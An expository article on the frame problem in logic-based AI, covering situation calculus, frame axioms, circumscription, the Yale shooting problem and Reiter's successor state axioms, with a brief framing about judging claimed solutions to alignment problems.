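# The Frame Problem in Classical AI and Claims That Alignment Problems Are Solved

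## Describing change in logic, and where the frame problem came from

The frame problem, a problem in artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, began as the difficulty of describing in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* and sketched three ways of dealing with it, none of which they had worked out. Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, later used the same name for the much wider question of how a mind finds the few things that matter to its situation among the many that it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* describes the narrow problem as more or less solved, but says the wider one remains a genuine threat for philosophers who take thinking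 to be computation over a set of propositions.

### A program that deduces what to do

The difficulty arises for programs like the "advice taker", which McCarthy had proposed ten years earlier in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). The advice taker would hold a list of premises in a formal language, draw immediate conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that took the form of an instruction. Other programs of the time manipulated formulas to prove theorems in logic or geometry, but their programmers had built the search methods into the code. The advice taker would hold its methods as sentences too, so that a person could improve its behaviour by telling it something. McCarthy preferred declarative sentences to commands, partly because their meaning depends less on their order, which makes it easier to add an afterthought.

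By 1969 the plan was more detailed. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a "reasoning program", perhaps equipped with television cameras and artificial arms, whose goals and rules about how the world behaves are sentences of logic. The program looks for a strategy that it can prove will reach the goal, then executes it. Its information is adequate, in their sense, if "this strategy will work" follows logically from the sentences in its memory. They thought another possible way to create machine intelligence, simulating natural selection on a computer, was dangerous because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control". They preferred to understand intelligence first, and expected that approach to succeed sooner.

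A working program of roughly this kind already existed. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) describes QA3, a theorem prover at the Stanford Research Institute that treated questions about what to do as questions about whether a suitable state exists. In the simplest example, an object is at point b. One axiom states that pushing the object from b to c puts it at c, and another that pushing it from c to d puts it at d. The user asks whether there is a state in which the object is at d. QA3 proves that there is by constructing an expression for the state that results from pushing the object from c to d in the state that results from pushing it from b to c. Read from the inside out, this expression is a plan to push the object first to c and then to d. Green used the same method to solve the "Monkey and Bananas" and "Tower of Hanoi" puzzles and practical problems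 for a simple robot.

In Green's example world, only the object's position can change, and every action changes it. The frame problem arises when a second changeable feature is added.

### Situations, fluents and effect axioms

McCarthy and Hayes used a language called the situation calculus. A situation is "the complete state of the universe at an instant of time". Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a program has only some facts about it and deduces others from them. A fluent is a function of situations. The fluents that matter here are facts or properties whose truth can change from one situation to another, such as "it is raining at x". The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action a in situation s.

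An effect axiom states what an action changes, together with the conditions under which it does so. One of McCarthy and Hayes's own examples concerns a safe. With the symbols renamed and the conditions reordered, it reads:

At(p, x, s) ∧ Fits(k, x) ∧ Has(p, k, s) → Open(x, result(p, Unlock(x, k), s))

If person p is at safe x in situation s, p has key k, and k fits x, then x is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with k. The letters are variables, so one formula covers every person, key, safe and situation.

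In deduction, a situation and the one before it are separate objects that share only what the axioms imply they share. This is true even of s and result(p, Unlock(x, k), s), which a human reader would take to be much the same world except for one open door.

### Painting and moving an object

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the consequence with two actions, painting and moving. Written in the situation calculus, with the person left out for brevity, the effect axioms are:

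(E1) Colour(x, c, result(Paint(x, c), s))

(E2) Position(x, p, result(Move(x, p), s))

After anyone paints an object x with colour c, x has colour c. After anyone moves x to place p, x is at p. In the initial situation, S0, object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints A blue, which leads to S1, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to S2. What do the two rules imply about A in S2?

From E1 we can deduce that A is blue in S1, and from E2 that A is in the garden in S2, but we can't deduce that A is blue in S2. Premises entail a conclusion only if the conclusion is true in every world where all the premises are true, so a single counterexample defeats the entailment. One counterexample is a world in which carrying anything into a garden turns it green. Painting an object there still gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object still puts it where the mover wanted it, so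 both axioms are true, but A is green in S2. Nobody believes that gardens work like this, but the premises don't rule it out.

The obvious remedy is to add it. A frame axiom states that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged, and the example calls for two:

(F1) Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, result(Move(x, p), s))

(F2) Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, result(Paint(x, c), s))

Moving an object does not change its colour (F1), and painting it does not change its position (F2). Since A is blue in S1, it follows from F1 that A is blue in S2. This deduction does not use F2, but F2 is needed to show that A is still in the house after it is painted.

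F1 and F2 are still not enough, because they cover only the object that somebody moves or paints. If a second object B is in the same house, further formulas have to state that B keeps its colour and its place while somebody moves or paints A. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give a more complicated case in their teaching slides on knowledge representation. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, so "broken" is a fluent that dropping can change. It still needs a frame axiom stating that an unbroken object stays unbroken when somebody drops something else, or when the object is not fragile.

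### The telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes ran into this while trying to prove that an ordinary plan would work. A person p wants to talk to q, and plans to look up q's number in the telephone book and dial it. Their premises seem generous. In the initial situation, p has the book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home. If p looks up a number in the book, p learns it. If p dials q's number from a telephone and q is at home at the time, p will be in conversation with q.

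The conclusion does not follow. Dialling happens in the situation that results from looking up the number, and nothing guarantees that q is still at home or that p still has a telephone by then. Schubert (1990), retelling the example in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, wrote that the axioms did not rule out that consulting the book would make the telephone disappear. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the premise about looking up numbers that q remains wherever q was and that p keeps whatever p had. They reported that this works, and called the additions "quite ad hoc".

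Schubert also objected that such additions are implausible in any world with more than one agent. One person may leave the house while another is looking through a directory. The proof succeeds with the repaired premise, but that premise states as a law something that is sometimes false.

In a later section titled "The Frame Problem", McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 paper returned to the problem. They first proposed attaching a number of fluents to a "frame", which gave the problem its name, and describing an action by listing the fluents in the frame that it changes. All the others would be presumed to stay the same. They had in mind how a programming language such as ALGOL treats variables. An instruction that gives p's location a new value changes only that variable, and the programmer doesn't have to state that the others keep their values. Another proposal drew on the philosopher Nicholas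 Rescher's work on hypothetical reasoning. It was to carry every fluent over into the new situation, accept that the result will often contradict itself, and then restore consistency by a systematic procedure. McCarthy and Hayes had not investigated this proposal in detail.

### What the frame axioms cost

McCarthy and Hayes noted that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn conditions. The exact number is slightly lower because actions do change some fluents. A modest domain with 20 actions and 50 fluents has 1,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 40 pairs need an effect axiom to state the change, and the other 960 need a frame axiom to state that nothing changes. The designer therefore writes 24 frame axioms for every effect axiom. With 100 actions and 500 fluents, and still two changes per action, there are 200 effect axioms and 49,800 frame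 axioms. These totals assume one formula per pair, but Brachman and Levesque's example of fragile objects shows that some pairs need more.

Extending such a description is also laborious. Anyone who adds a fifty-first fluent to the smaller domain must check all 20 actions and add a frame axiom for each one that does not change the new fluent. Adding a twenty-first action instead requires two effect axioms and 48 frame axioms.

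Using the axioms takes work, as well as writing them. *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* (Raphael, 1970) listed the disadvantages of a robot system built on Green's idea. The first was that the system had to re-establish all unchanged and irrelevant properties of the world after every change of state. In the 50-fluent domain, a program must make 480 separate deductions that something has not changed to fully describe the world at the end of a ten-step plan.

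Needing 960 axioms is especially irritating because they are almost all alike. Brachman and Levesque observed that few actions affect any given fluent, as did Schubert. Hayes wrote in 1987, in a sentence Schubert used as an epigraph, that one feels there should be some "economical and principled way" of stating what an action changes without listing what it doesn't change.

### Rules with open-ended exceptions

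A single rule could replace the whole list, namely that an action leaves a fluent unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this default by its usual name, the common sense law of inertia, and treats the technical frame problem as the task of formalising it. Classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematical proof, cannot express the rule because it is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises entails a conclusion, it still entails that conclusion when any premise is added. A proof depends only on the premises it uses, so later additions cannot undo it.

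Suppose the designer later adds an axiom for an exception like the encyclopedia's, that any object moved into the pot of white paint in the garden comes out white. If somebody then moves A, still blue, into the pot, the new axiom implies that A is white, while F1, which is still in force, implies that A is blue. Given the further premise that nothing is blue and white all over at once, the description contradicts itself, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. McCarthy had wanted a program that would take afterthoughts easily. Monotonic logic can accommodate an afterthought that adds to the program's conclusions, but not one that should make it withdraw a conclusion.

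The designer can rewrite F1 so that it applies to every destination except the paint pot, and can exclude any number of other places in the same way, provided that somebody can finish the list. If nobody can, the designer could add a catch-all condition to the axiom, such as "unless p is a place that changes the colour of things". But a program can use that axiom only after it has proved that the garden is not such a place, and if its premises do not settle the question, it can conclude nothing about A's colour. In everyday reasoning, people conclude that A is still blue because they have heard of nothing that would change it, but a classical proof cannot use "I have no evidence of an exception" as a premise.

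McCarthy and Hayes saw this in the telephone example, where it affects the effects of actions as well as the non-effects. The page with q's number may be missing, p may be blind, somebody may have inked the number out, the company may have printed it wrongly, or q may suddenly be incapacitated. One can add a condition to exclude each of these, but one can always invent more. They tentatively proposed letting the program write sentences of the form "normally, dialling leads to a conversation". A rule of inference would then allow the program to pass from "normally" to "probably" if the conclusion is consistent with everything else in its memory. If the memory contains the sentence that the telephone system is out of order, the program cannot make the inference. They thought that the same method might resolve many of the difficulties that had led them to frames. They also pointed out that no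 general procedure can compute whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others, and warned that the whole idea might prove useless.

A rule of this kind is non-monotonic, which means that an earlier conclusion may no longer follow once a new premise is added. Most later work on the frame problem in logic, including McCarthy's own method of circumscription, aimed to make such rules precise.

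### Two senses of "epistemological"

The 1969 paper also divides intelligence into two parts, a distinction that has since caused some confusion. The epistemological part is the representation of the world in a form where the solutions to problems follow from the facts expressed. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. McCarthy and Hayes regarded most AI research up to that time as work on the heuristic part, and confined their own paper to the epistemological part.

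To keep the two apart, they described a simpler companion to the reasoning program, the "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". It does no searching. An experimenter presents the steps of a proof, and the program checks them and acts once the proof has established that it should. The frame problem affects this program just as much as the reasoning program, because no experimenter can validly prove that A is still blue from premises that do not entail it. In the vocabulary of 1969, the frame problem is therefore epistemological, and a faster or better search would not solve it.

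Philosophers later came to use "epistemological" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "the epistemological frame problem" for the wider question about relevance, part of which McCarthy and Hayes would arguably have classed as heuristic. So "the epistemological frame problem is solved" can be true in McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 sense and false in the later one.

It is safer to use three separate names. The logical frame problem is how to represent the non-effects of actions in logic without writing a frame axiom for nearly every pair of action and fluent. The computational frame problem is how to compute an action's consequences without having to go through its non-effects. The relevance problem is how an agent determines what bears on its situation when anything it knows might.

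Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their designers, their users or humanity at large intend or value. The history of the frame problem gives us reason to ask whether a claimed solution to an alignment problem solves the problem people were worried about, or only a version with added assumptions or a smaller scope.

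## Circumscription and the Yale shooting problem

McCarthy proposed circumscription for reasoning with open-ended exceptions. It is a method for concluding that the things known to have some property are the only things that have it. *Circumscription* (1980) introduced it with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. Suppose somebody suggests crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle doesn't rule out a bridge, and if we add that there isn't one, the same person can suggest a helicopter, or object that the boat may leak or have no oars. We can't finish listing these exclusions, just as we can't finish listing the exceptions to a frame axiom.

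People who solve such puzzles assume that the only relevant objects are those the puzzle mentions or implies, and that the boat can be used unless the known facts imply otherwise. McCarthy meant circumscription to make this assumption precise. He called it a rule of conjecture because somebody who met these six people on a real river bank would treat the absence of a bridge only as a hypothesis.

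### What circumscription adds to the axioms

The extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of. Let A(P) be a set of axioms about a predicate P, written as one sentence. To circumscribe P is to add the claim that no predicate with a strictly smaller extension would satisfy the axioms too:

Circ(A; P) = A(P) ∧ ¬∃p (A(p) ∧ p < P)

Here A(p) is the same sentence with p in place of P, and p < P means that P is true of everything p is true of and at least one thing more. The formula is second-order because it quantifies over predicates, not only objects.

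Circumscription has an equivalent definition in terms of models. A model of the axioms is a possible world in which they are all true. It is minimal in P if no other model agrees with it on everything except P and has a smaller extension for P. The circumscribed axioms entail exactly what is true in every minimal model.

In one of McCarthy's examples, the axioms state that A, B and C are blocks. Those three are the only blocks in every minimal model, so circumscription lets us conclude that there are no others. If we add that D is a block, this conclusion no longer follows, which makes the method non-monotonic. In another example, the only axiom is that A is a block or B is a block. A is the only block in some minimal models, and B is the only block in the rest. Neither set of blocks contains the other, so we can conclude only that either A or B is the only block.

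McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, extended the method to rules with exceptions. He introduced a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and minimised that. A reduced version of his main example has two rules:

(B1) Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x)

(B2) Ostrich(x) → Ab(x)

Suppose we add the facts that Tweety and Joe are birds, that Joe is an ostrich and that Tweety is not. We can't conclude in classical logic that Tweety flies, because the premises leave open whether Tweety is abnormal. We can conclude it if we circumscribe Ab. B2 makes Joe abnormal in every model, but nothing makes Tweety abnormal. A model in which both birds are abnormal is not minimal, because there is another in which only Joe is. Tweety is therefore normal in every minimal model and, by B1, flies. If we later learn that Tweety has a broken wing, we can add that birds with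 broken wings are abnormal. The conclusion then no longer follows, and we don't have to rewrite B1.

When comparing models, we also have to decide which other predicates may differ between them. Flies must be free to vary here. Otherwise we could compare a world in which Tweety does not fly only with other such worlds, and B1 makes Tweety abnormal in all of them. But if Ostrich may vary as well, and the axioms name no ostrich, it follows that there are no ostriches, since each one would add an abnormality. McCarthy listed this among the method's unwanted conclusions. The choice of what may vary is not one of the axioms. He suggested keeping it in a separate "policy" database, but said this was somewhat unsatisfactory.

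### One axiom in place of the frame axioms

The same device can express the law of inertia. To cover all fluents with one formula, we treat them as objects and write Holds(f, s) for "fluent f is true in situation s". The axiom is then:

(I) Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s))

If f is true in s, it is still true after action a, unless f is abnormal with respect to a in s. "Abnormal" means only that doing a in s stops f from being true, not that the event is rare or strange. The designer states which abnormalities the known effects of actions involve, and minimising Ab is supposed to rule out all the others.

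McCarthy wrote axioms for a world of blocks that can be moved and painted, in which an object keeps its location and colour unless it is abnormal in the relevant respect. Moving an object makes it abnormal with respect to location, and painting it makes it abnormal with respect to colour. If somebody paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, it stays blue because no axiom makes it abnormal with respect to colour during the move. Somebody can later add an axiom that moving an object into a pot of white paint makes it abnormal with respect to colour, without causing a contradiction.

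In the domain with 20 actions and 50 fluents, one inertia axiom and 40 abnormality statements (one per effect axiom) replace 960 frame axioms. Adding another fluent requires no new axioms for the actions that don't change it.

McCarthy wrote that his axioms solve the frame problem for this blocks world. But in the same draft, dated February 1985, he reported a problem he had found shortly before a workshop deadline. For one set of axioms about a canary, minimising abnormality left open whether the canary flies. It was either an abnormal object, since objects normally don't fly, or an abnormal canary, since canaries normally do, and each choice gave a minimal model. McCarthy thought he could fix this by giving some abnormalities priority over others, but he had no general rule for setting the priorities.

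### Load, wait, shoot

By the mid-1980s logicians had studied the technical properties of non-monotonic logics, while other researchers were using default rules informally in programs for understanding stories or conversation. Few people had checked whether the logics gave the intended answers in practical cases. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, did so with a short story that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. A person, whom later papers call Fred, is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits and then shoots Fred. The task is to infer whether Fred is dead.

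Their theory consists of the inertia axiom I and three others, given here with "not alive" in place of their separate fact "dead":

(Y1) Holds(Alive, S0)

(Y2) Holds(Loaded, result(Load, s))

(Y3) Holds(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, Shoot, s) ∧ ¬Holds(Alive, result(Shoot, s))

Fred is alive in the initial situation S0. Loading the gun makes it loaded. If the gun is loaded when somebody shoots Fred, he is not alive afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot. Loading leads from S0 to S1, waiting from S1 to S2, and shooting from S2 to S3. No axiom connects waiting with any change, so we would expect waiting to change nothing.

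We build the first minimal model by starting at S0 and working forwards, assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms require it. Loading the gun does not affect Fred, so he is alive in S1, and by Y2 the gun is loaded. Waiting affects neither fluent, so in S2 Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded. Y3 then applies, so Fred's being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot, and he is dead in S3.

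We get the second model by starting at the end and assuming that Fred's being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shot in S2. Then, by Y3, the gun can't be loaded in S2. But by Y2 it is loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Axiom I allows this only if Loaded is abnormal with respect to waiting in S1. Nothing else has to be abnormal, so Fred is alive in S1, in S2 and, after the shot, in S3.

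| | After loading (S1) | After waiting (S2) | After shooting (S3) | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | Ab(Alive, Shoot, S2) |
| Second model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | Ab(Loaded, Wait, S1) |

The second story is implausible, but it satisfies all four axioms and is also minimal. At least one of the three events must involve an abnormality. If loading and waiting involved none, the gun would be loaded in S2, and the shot would then be abnormal by Y3. Each model has exactly one abnormality, but a different one, so neither set of abnormalities contains the other. Counting abnormalities would not distinguish the models either.

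Hanks and McDermott concluded that these are the only two minimal models. The circumscribed axioms therefore entail only what is true in both, namely that Fred is alive and the gun is loaded in S1, and that Fred is alive in S2. They do not entail that he is dead in S3. The same happens with "A is a block or B is a block", although nobody wrote a disjunction into the Yale axioms.

A theory can rightly have two minimal models when its default rules conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, we have no basis for concluding whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. The Yale theory has only one default rule, which conflicts with itself because assuming persistence at one step can rule out persistence at another. Anyone who hears the Yale story also knows that the shot kills the victim.

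Hanks and McDermott found the same fault, with the same two outcomes, in Raymond Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own non-monotonic logic. It also persisted when they replaced the situation calculus with a different representation of time. Hector Geffner later described the fault as a violation of causality in a discussion among logicians, ETAI's *Colloquium Actions and Change*. After hearing about the loading and the wait, we believe that the gun is loaded. When we add the shot, we no longer believe it, so a later event has changed our belief about an earlier time.

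### Preferring later changes

The abnormality occurs with the shot in the intended model and earlier, during the wait, in the other. Hanks and McDermott suggested that we want the models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. Yoav Shoham called these models "chronologically minimal". Someone who reasons forwards in time decides whether the gun is loaded before considering whether Fred survives, and so never has a reason to suppose that it became unloaded.

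In his 1986 Yale thesis, Shoham built the logic of chronological ignorance on this idea. It minimises what is known about each situation instead of what is true in it. For a restricted class of theories, it yields a single chronologically minimal model. Tin (1990) later took up the logic in *Computing with Causal Theories*.

Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence* (1986), obtained the same effect by generalising circumscription. He represented time as a series of instants and called a fact "clipped" at the instant it stops being true. One model is at least as good as another if every clipping in the first either also occurs in the second or comes after some clipping that occurs only in the second. In Kautz's version of the story, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded at time 1, and somebody fires it at time 3. A model in which the gun becomes unloaded at time 2 is worse than one in which nothing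 changes before time 4. Kautz wrote this preference as a second-order formula and proved from it that Fred is not alive at time 4.

In the same paper he gave a counterexample to his own method. He leaves his car in a parking lot in the morning, and at time 1000 he glances out of the window and sees that it is gone. Since the method prefers late changes, it implies that the car stayed there until the last possible moment before he looked. But he has no reason to think so, because somebody could have stolen it five minutes after he parked.

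Simple minimisation fails in the gun example but gives a sensible answer here. If the car was there at time 1 and gone at time 1000, it could have disappeared at any of 999 instants. Each possibility involves one clipping and none contains another, so simple minimisation leaves the time open. The chronological preference rejects 998 of them without any evidence against them. It improves on simple minimisation only when we have independent reason to disbelieve the earlier change.

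In *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), Baker and Ginsberg discussed a related failure, the "murder mystery", which they adapted from another of Kautz's examples. We don't know whether the gun is loaded. Somebody shoots at Fred and then waits, after which Fred is dead. We would conclude that the gun was loaded and that the shot killed him. Because the chronological method favours later changes, it implies that Fred survived the shot and died for no reason during the wait. Reversing the preference, so that changes occur as early as possible, puts Fred's death at the right time but still does not imply that the gun was loaded.

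Kautz thought that the order of events often gives the right answer because it reflects the order of causes, and that handling persistence properly required a richer theory of causation.

### Minimising causes

In *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, Lifschitz (1987) put causation into the axioms. The designer states that an action causes a fluent to take a certain value, as in Causes(Shoot, Alive, false), and lists the conditions for the action to succeed, such as the gun being loaded. A further axiom allows a fluent to change only if a successful action causes the change. The method then minimises Causes instead of Ab, using only simple forms of circumscription.

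This excludes the second model because Causes, unlike Ab, does not mention a situation. Shooting causes death as a general fact, even when the gun is empty. Both models therefore contain the two causal connections that the designer wrote down, one for loading and one for shooting. The second model, in which the gun unloads itself during the wait, also needs a third, Causes(Wait, Loaded, false). The intended model has strictly fewer causal connections, so the second is not minimal. Minimizing Causes also gives the right answer to the murder mystery. If the gun was loaded, the existing connection between shooting and death explains why Fred is dead, while any other explanation requires a new connection.

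This method has trouble with indirect effects, which is known as the ramification problem. Suppose we add a fluent Dead and state that Fred is dead if and only if he is not alive. We would like to conclude that shooting causes him to be dead as well as not alive. Baker and Ginsberg pointed out that this does not follow, because there is another minimal set of causes in which loading the gun kills Fred. This set includes additional causal connections for loading, but it omits the one between shooting and Dead, because Fred is already dead when somebody shoots him. Neither set contains the other, so the theory again fails to rule out an obviously wrong account, here that loading the gun kills Fred.

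Designers could avoid this by listing every indirect effect, but they generally can't, since some effects follow only from constraints on what the world can be like after an action. Baker and Ginsberg reviewed several suggested remedies and found none completely satisfactory. They also reported Hanks and McDermott's objection that non-monotonic logic was meant to let people describe the world naturally, and that these descriptions of causality were not natural.

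### Baker's repair

Andrew Baker kept abnormality but changed which models are comparable. A situation such as S2 results from a particular history, loading and then waiting. In the original method, a model in which the gun was unloaded at S2 could avoid an abnormality there. Baker's simplest proposal, made in 1989 and developed in a longer paper in 1991, was to let the function "result" vary when we compare models. Waiting could then lead to a different situation where the gun is still loaded, as long as such a situation exists.

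Baker and Ginsberg made this idea easier to follow. They distinguished a situation from its state, which is a complete list of the values of the fluents, such as [alive, loaded]. Many situations can share a state. They then added two axioms. Under the first, if a fluent is abnormal with respect to an action in some situation, it is also abnormal with respect to that action in the corresponding state. Under the second, for every state there is at least one situation in that state, whether or not it occurs in the story. They then minimised abnormality over states and let everything else vary.

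By the second of these axioms, there is a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting him there would kill him, so Alive is abnormal with respect to Shoot in the state [alive, loaded] in every model, whatever happens during the wait. A model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait still has this abnormality, and it has another because Loaded is abnormal with respect to Wait in the same state. The intended model, in which Fred dies, now has strictly fewer abnormalities.

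The method also solves the murder mystery and handles some indirect effects. In a blocks world example, moving a block to a new place implies that it is no longer in the old one because, by a general axiom, a block can be in only one place at a time.

It also gives a reasonable answer about Kautz's car. If the car disappeared during a period of only waiting, then being parked is abnormal with respect to waiting in that state. The abnormality is the same whenever the car disappeared, so the 999 possibilities are equally good and the time remains open. The drawback is that waiting can now remove the car whenever the world is in that state. If the owner gets the car back and parks it in exactly the same circumstances, the theory no longer implies that it will stay there.

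The state must also describe the situation completely, and the designer must supply the list of fluents that make up the state. Baker and Ginsberg called these conditions "fairly restrictive". Some combinations of fluent values are impossible, such as one that puts two blocks in the same place, so the axiom that every state has a situation must exclude them. Baker and Ginsberg did this by adding a predicate for inconsistent states, which they minimised first. They then minimised the ways actions can fail, and after that the ways fluents can change. Without this order, there could be a model in which nothing changes because every action fails.

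### What the example implied for logic-based AI

Hanks and McDermott concluded from their example that the non-monotonic logics they had examined were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of default reasoning. Their procedural alternative was a program by Hanks that computed how long facts persist by working forwards through time. In their first report, from October 1985, they had also concluded that if such a program was the best description of the reasoning, logic looked less attractive as a language for AI.

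They also objected to the repairs. They accepted that an elaborate enough form of circumscription could express a preference for late changes, but circumscription had been appealing because one simple operation, the same for every problem, was supposed to minimise predicates in just the right way. If somebody first has to discover that late changes are preferable and then construct a formula to produce that result, the preference is the real theory and the formula explains nothing further. They wrote that such formulas usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

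McCarthy replied to Hanks and McDermott in January 1986, in a letter preserved with his *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He agreed that their example posed important problems, but was surprised that they were so generally pessimistic on so little evidence. They had shown that certain axioms failed, and he thought all three logics might succeed with different ones, for instance by treating causes as objects. He said that to establish a negative conclusion, they would need to find a general property of common-sense reasoning that logic-based systems lacked. This had happened once before, when researchers discovered that common sense is non-monotonic and that everything previously called logic was monotonic.

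He also rejected the idea that circumscription should yield a single minimal model. In the Nixon case, he wrote, it did exactly what it should, because a large store of common-sense facts should settle the questions it can and leave the rest open. He conceded that this did not solve the shooting problem.

McCarthy was right about the first conclusion. In 1987 Lifschitz published an account that minimised causes, much as the letter had suggested, and derived Fred's death using only simple forms of circumscription. Baker's repair derived the same result without a predicate for causes. The original failure came from particular axioms and a particular way of comparing models.

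Hanks and McDermott's second conclusion is better supported. Each repair depends on a substantive idea about change: that effects follow causes in time, that nothing changes without a cause, or that an action's effects depend on the present state and not on the past. Circumscription supplied none of these ideas. Researchers found them by working backward from the answer they wanted in one example, and the next example often exposed a fault. By 1989 researchers had proposed at least eight solutions, and Baker and Ginsberg reported that most had turned out to be flawed, with the flaws usually discovered in informal conversation.

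But the explicit logic made these faults easy to find. Kautz observed that people who think of defaults as preferences between models can more readily see the inadequacies of their own solutions, and his stolen car is a good example. Hanks's program worked through time in the same order that Kautz's formula preferred, so replacing the logic with a procedure would not have determined when the car disappeared. Both the program and the formula lacked information about what makes cars disappear.

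## The formalisms that gave the right answers

Someone who finds a parked car gone concludes that somebody drove it away, towed it or stole it, because few other things remove cars. In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed writing such knowledge into the axioms. For each kind of change, the designer lists the actions that can produce it, instead of listing what each action leaves unchanged. Schubert developed the idea in 1990 and called these formulas explanation closure axioms, because each lists every possible explanation for a change.

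One of his examples, adapted from Haas, concerns a robot that can stop holding an object in only two ways:

Holding(x, s) ∧ ¬Holding(x, result(a, s)) → a = PutDown(x) ∨ a = Drop(x)

If the robot walks to another room while holding a box, it is still holding the box when it arrives, because walking is neither putting the box down nor dropping it. The same formula covers painting, opening doors and every other action, and the proof uses only classical logic. An axiom of this kind also gives a sensible answer about Kautz's car. It implies that before he looked out of the window, somebody drove, towed or stole the car, but it doesn't specify when.

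Edwin Pednault, working at about the same time, had a procedure for generating frame axioms from effect axioms, assuming the effect axioms left nothing out. The designer no longer had to think of the frame axioms, but there were as many of them as before. Haas and Schubert needed far fewer axioms, but the designer had to write them by hand. Raymond Reiter combined the two approaches in a 1991 paper whose title includes the words "a simple solution (sometimes)".

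### Deriving a successor state axiom

Reiter's method turns the effect axioms for a fluent into a single formula, which he called a successor state axiom. The derivation below follows Brachman and Levesque's slides, *Actions* (2005), but uses the gun from the Yale shooting problem. Loaded(s) means that the gun is loaded in situation s. To give the gun a way of becoming unloaded, we add an action Unload. The effect axioms are:

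Loaded(result(Load, s))

¬Loaded(result(Unload, s))

The first step is to rewrite them with a variable a for the action:

a = Load → Loaded(result(a, s))

a = Unload → ¬Loaded(result(a, s))

If several actions could load the gun, the left-hand side would list them all, joined by "or", each with its own conditions.

The second step is to assume that these two formulas cover every way in which the gun can become loaded or unloaded. This gives two explanation closure axioms:

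¬Loaded(s) ∧ Loaded(result(a, s)) → a = Load

Loaded(s) ∧ ¬Loaded(result(a, s)) → a = Unload

Brachman and Levesque point out that these are frame axioms in another form. The second is equivalent to saying that a loaded gun stays loaded after any action other than unloading. Because a stands for any action, one formula replaces separate frame axioms for waiting, shooting and every other action.

The third step combines all four formulas into one:

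(R1) Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Unload)

The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action loaded it, or it was loaded before and the action did not unload it. For any fluent F, let P(a, s) be the conditions under which action a makes F true, and N(a, s) the conditions under which a makes F false. The general form is:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

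From right to left, if P holds, F is true afterwards by the effect axiom, and if F was already true and N does not hold, F stays true by explanation closure. From left to right, suppose F is true after the action. Then N does not hold, since otherwise F would be false. If F was false before, P must hold, because nothing else could have made F true. The equivalence requires that P and N never hold together. The designer must also state that different action names refer to different actions.

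The story contains no way of bringing Fred back to life, so his axiom has no P:

(R2) Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

As before, loading leads from S0 to S1, waiting to S2 and shooting to S3. By R1, the gun is loaded in S1 because the action was Load. It is still loaded in S2 because it was loaded in S1 and waiting is not unloading. By R2, Fred is alive in S3 only if he was alive in S2 and was not shot with a loaded gun. He was shot with a loaded gun, so he is dead in S3. The model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait violates R1, so no preference between models is needed to rule it out.

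A program can also run the calculation backwards. By R2, "Fred is alive in S3" is equivalent to "Fred is alive and the gun is not loaded in S2". Waiting changes neither fluent, so this is equivalent to the same statement about S1. But loading always leaves the gun loaded, so the statement is false whatever S0 was like. This procedure, called regression, reduces a question about the end of a plan to one about the initial situation. It uses only the fluents the answer depends on.

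### Seventy axioms instead of a thousand

Each action also needs a precondition axiom, which specifies when the action is possible. For example, Poss(Load, s) ↔ HasCartridge(s) means that loading is possible if and only if a cartridge is available. The domain with 20 actions and 50 fluents therefore needs 50 successor state axioms and 20 precondition axioms, or 70 in all. The earlier description used 40 effect axioms and 960 frame axioms, not counting preconditions. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, gives the worst case for the older method as twice the number of action-fluent pairs, here 2,000, because each pair can need one axiom for the fluent staying true and another for it staying false.

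The new axioms are not much longer than the old ones. With two effects per action, the domain has 40 effects spread over 50 successor state axioms, an average of less than one each. Adding a fifty-first fluent that no existing action changes requires one more axiom. Adding a twenty-first action with two effects requires a precondition axiom and changes to two successor state axioms, whereas the older method required 48 new frame axioms. The count leaves out the statements that the 20 actions are distinct, but a program can generate these from a fixed pattern.

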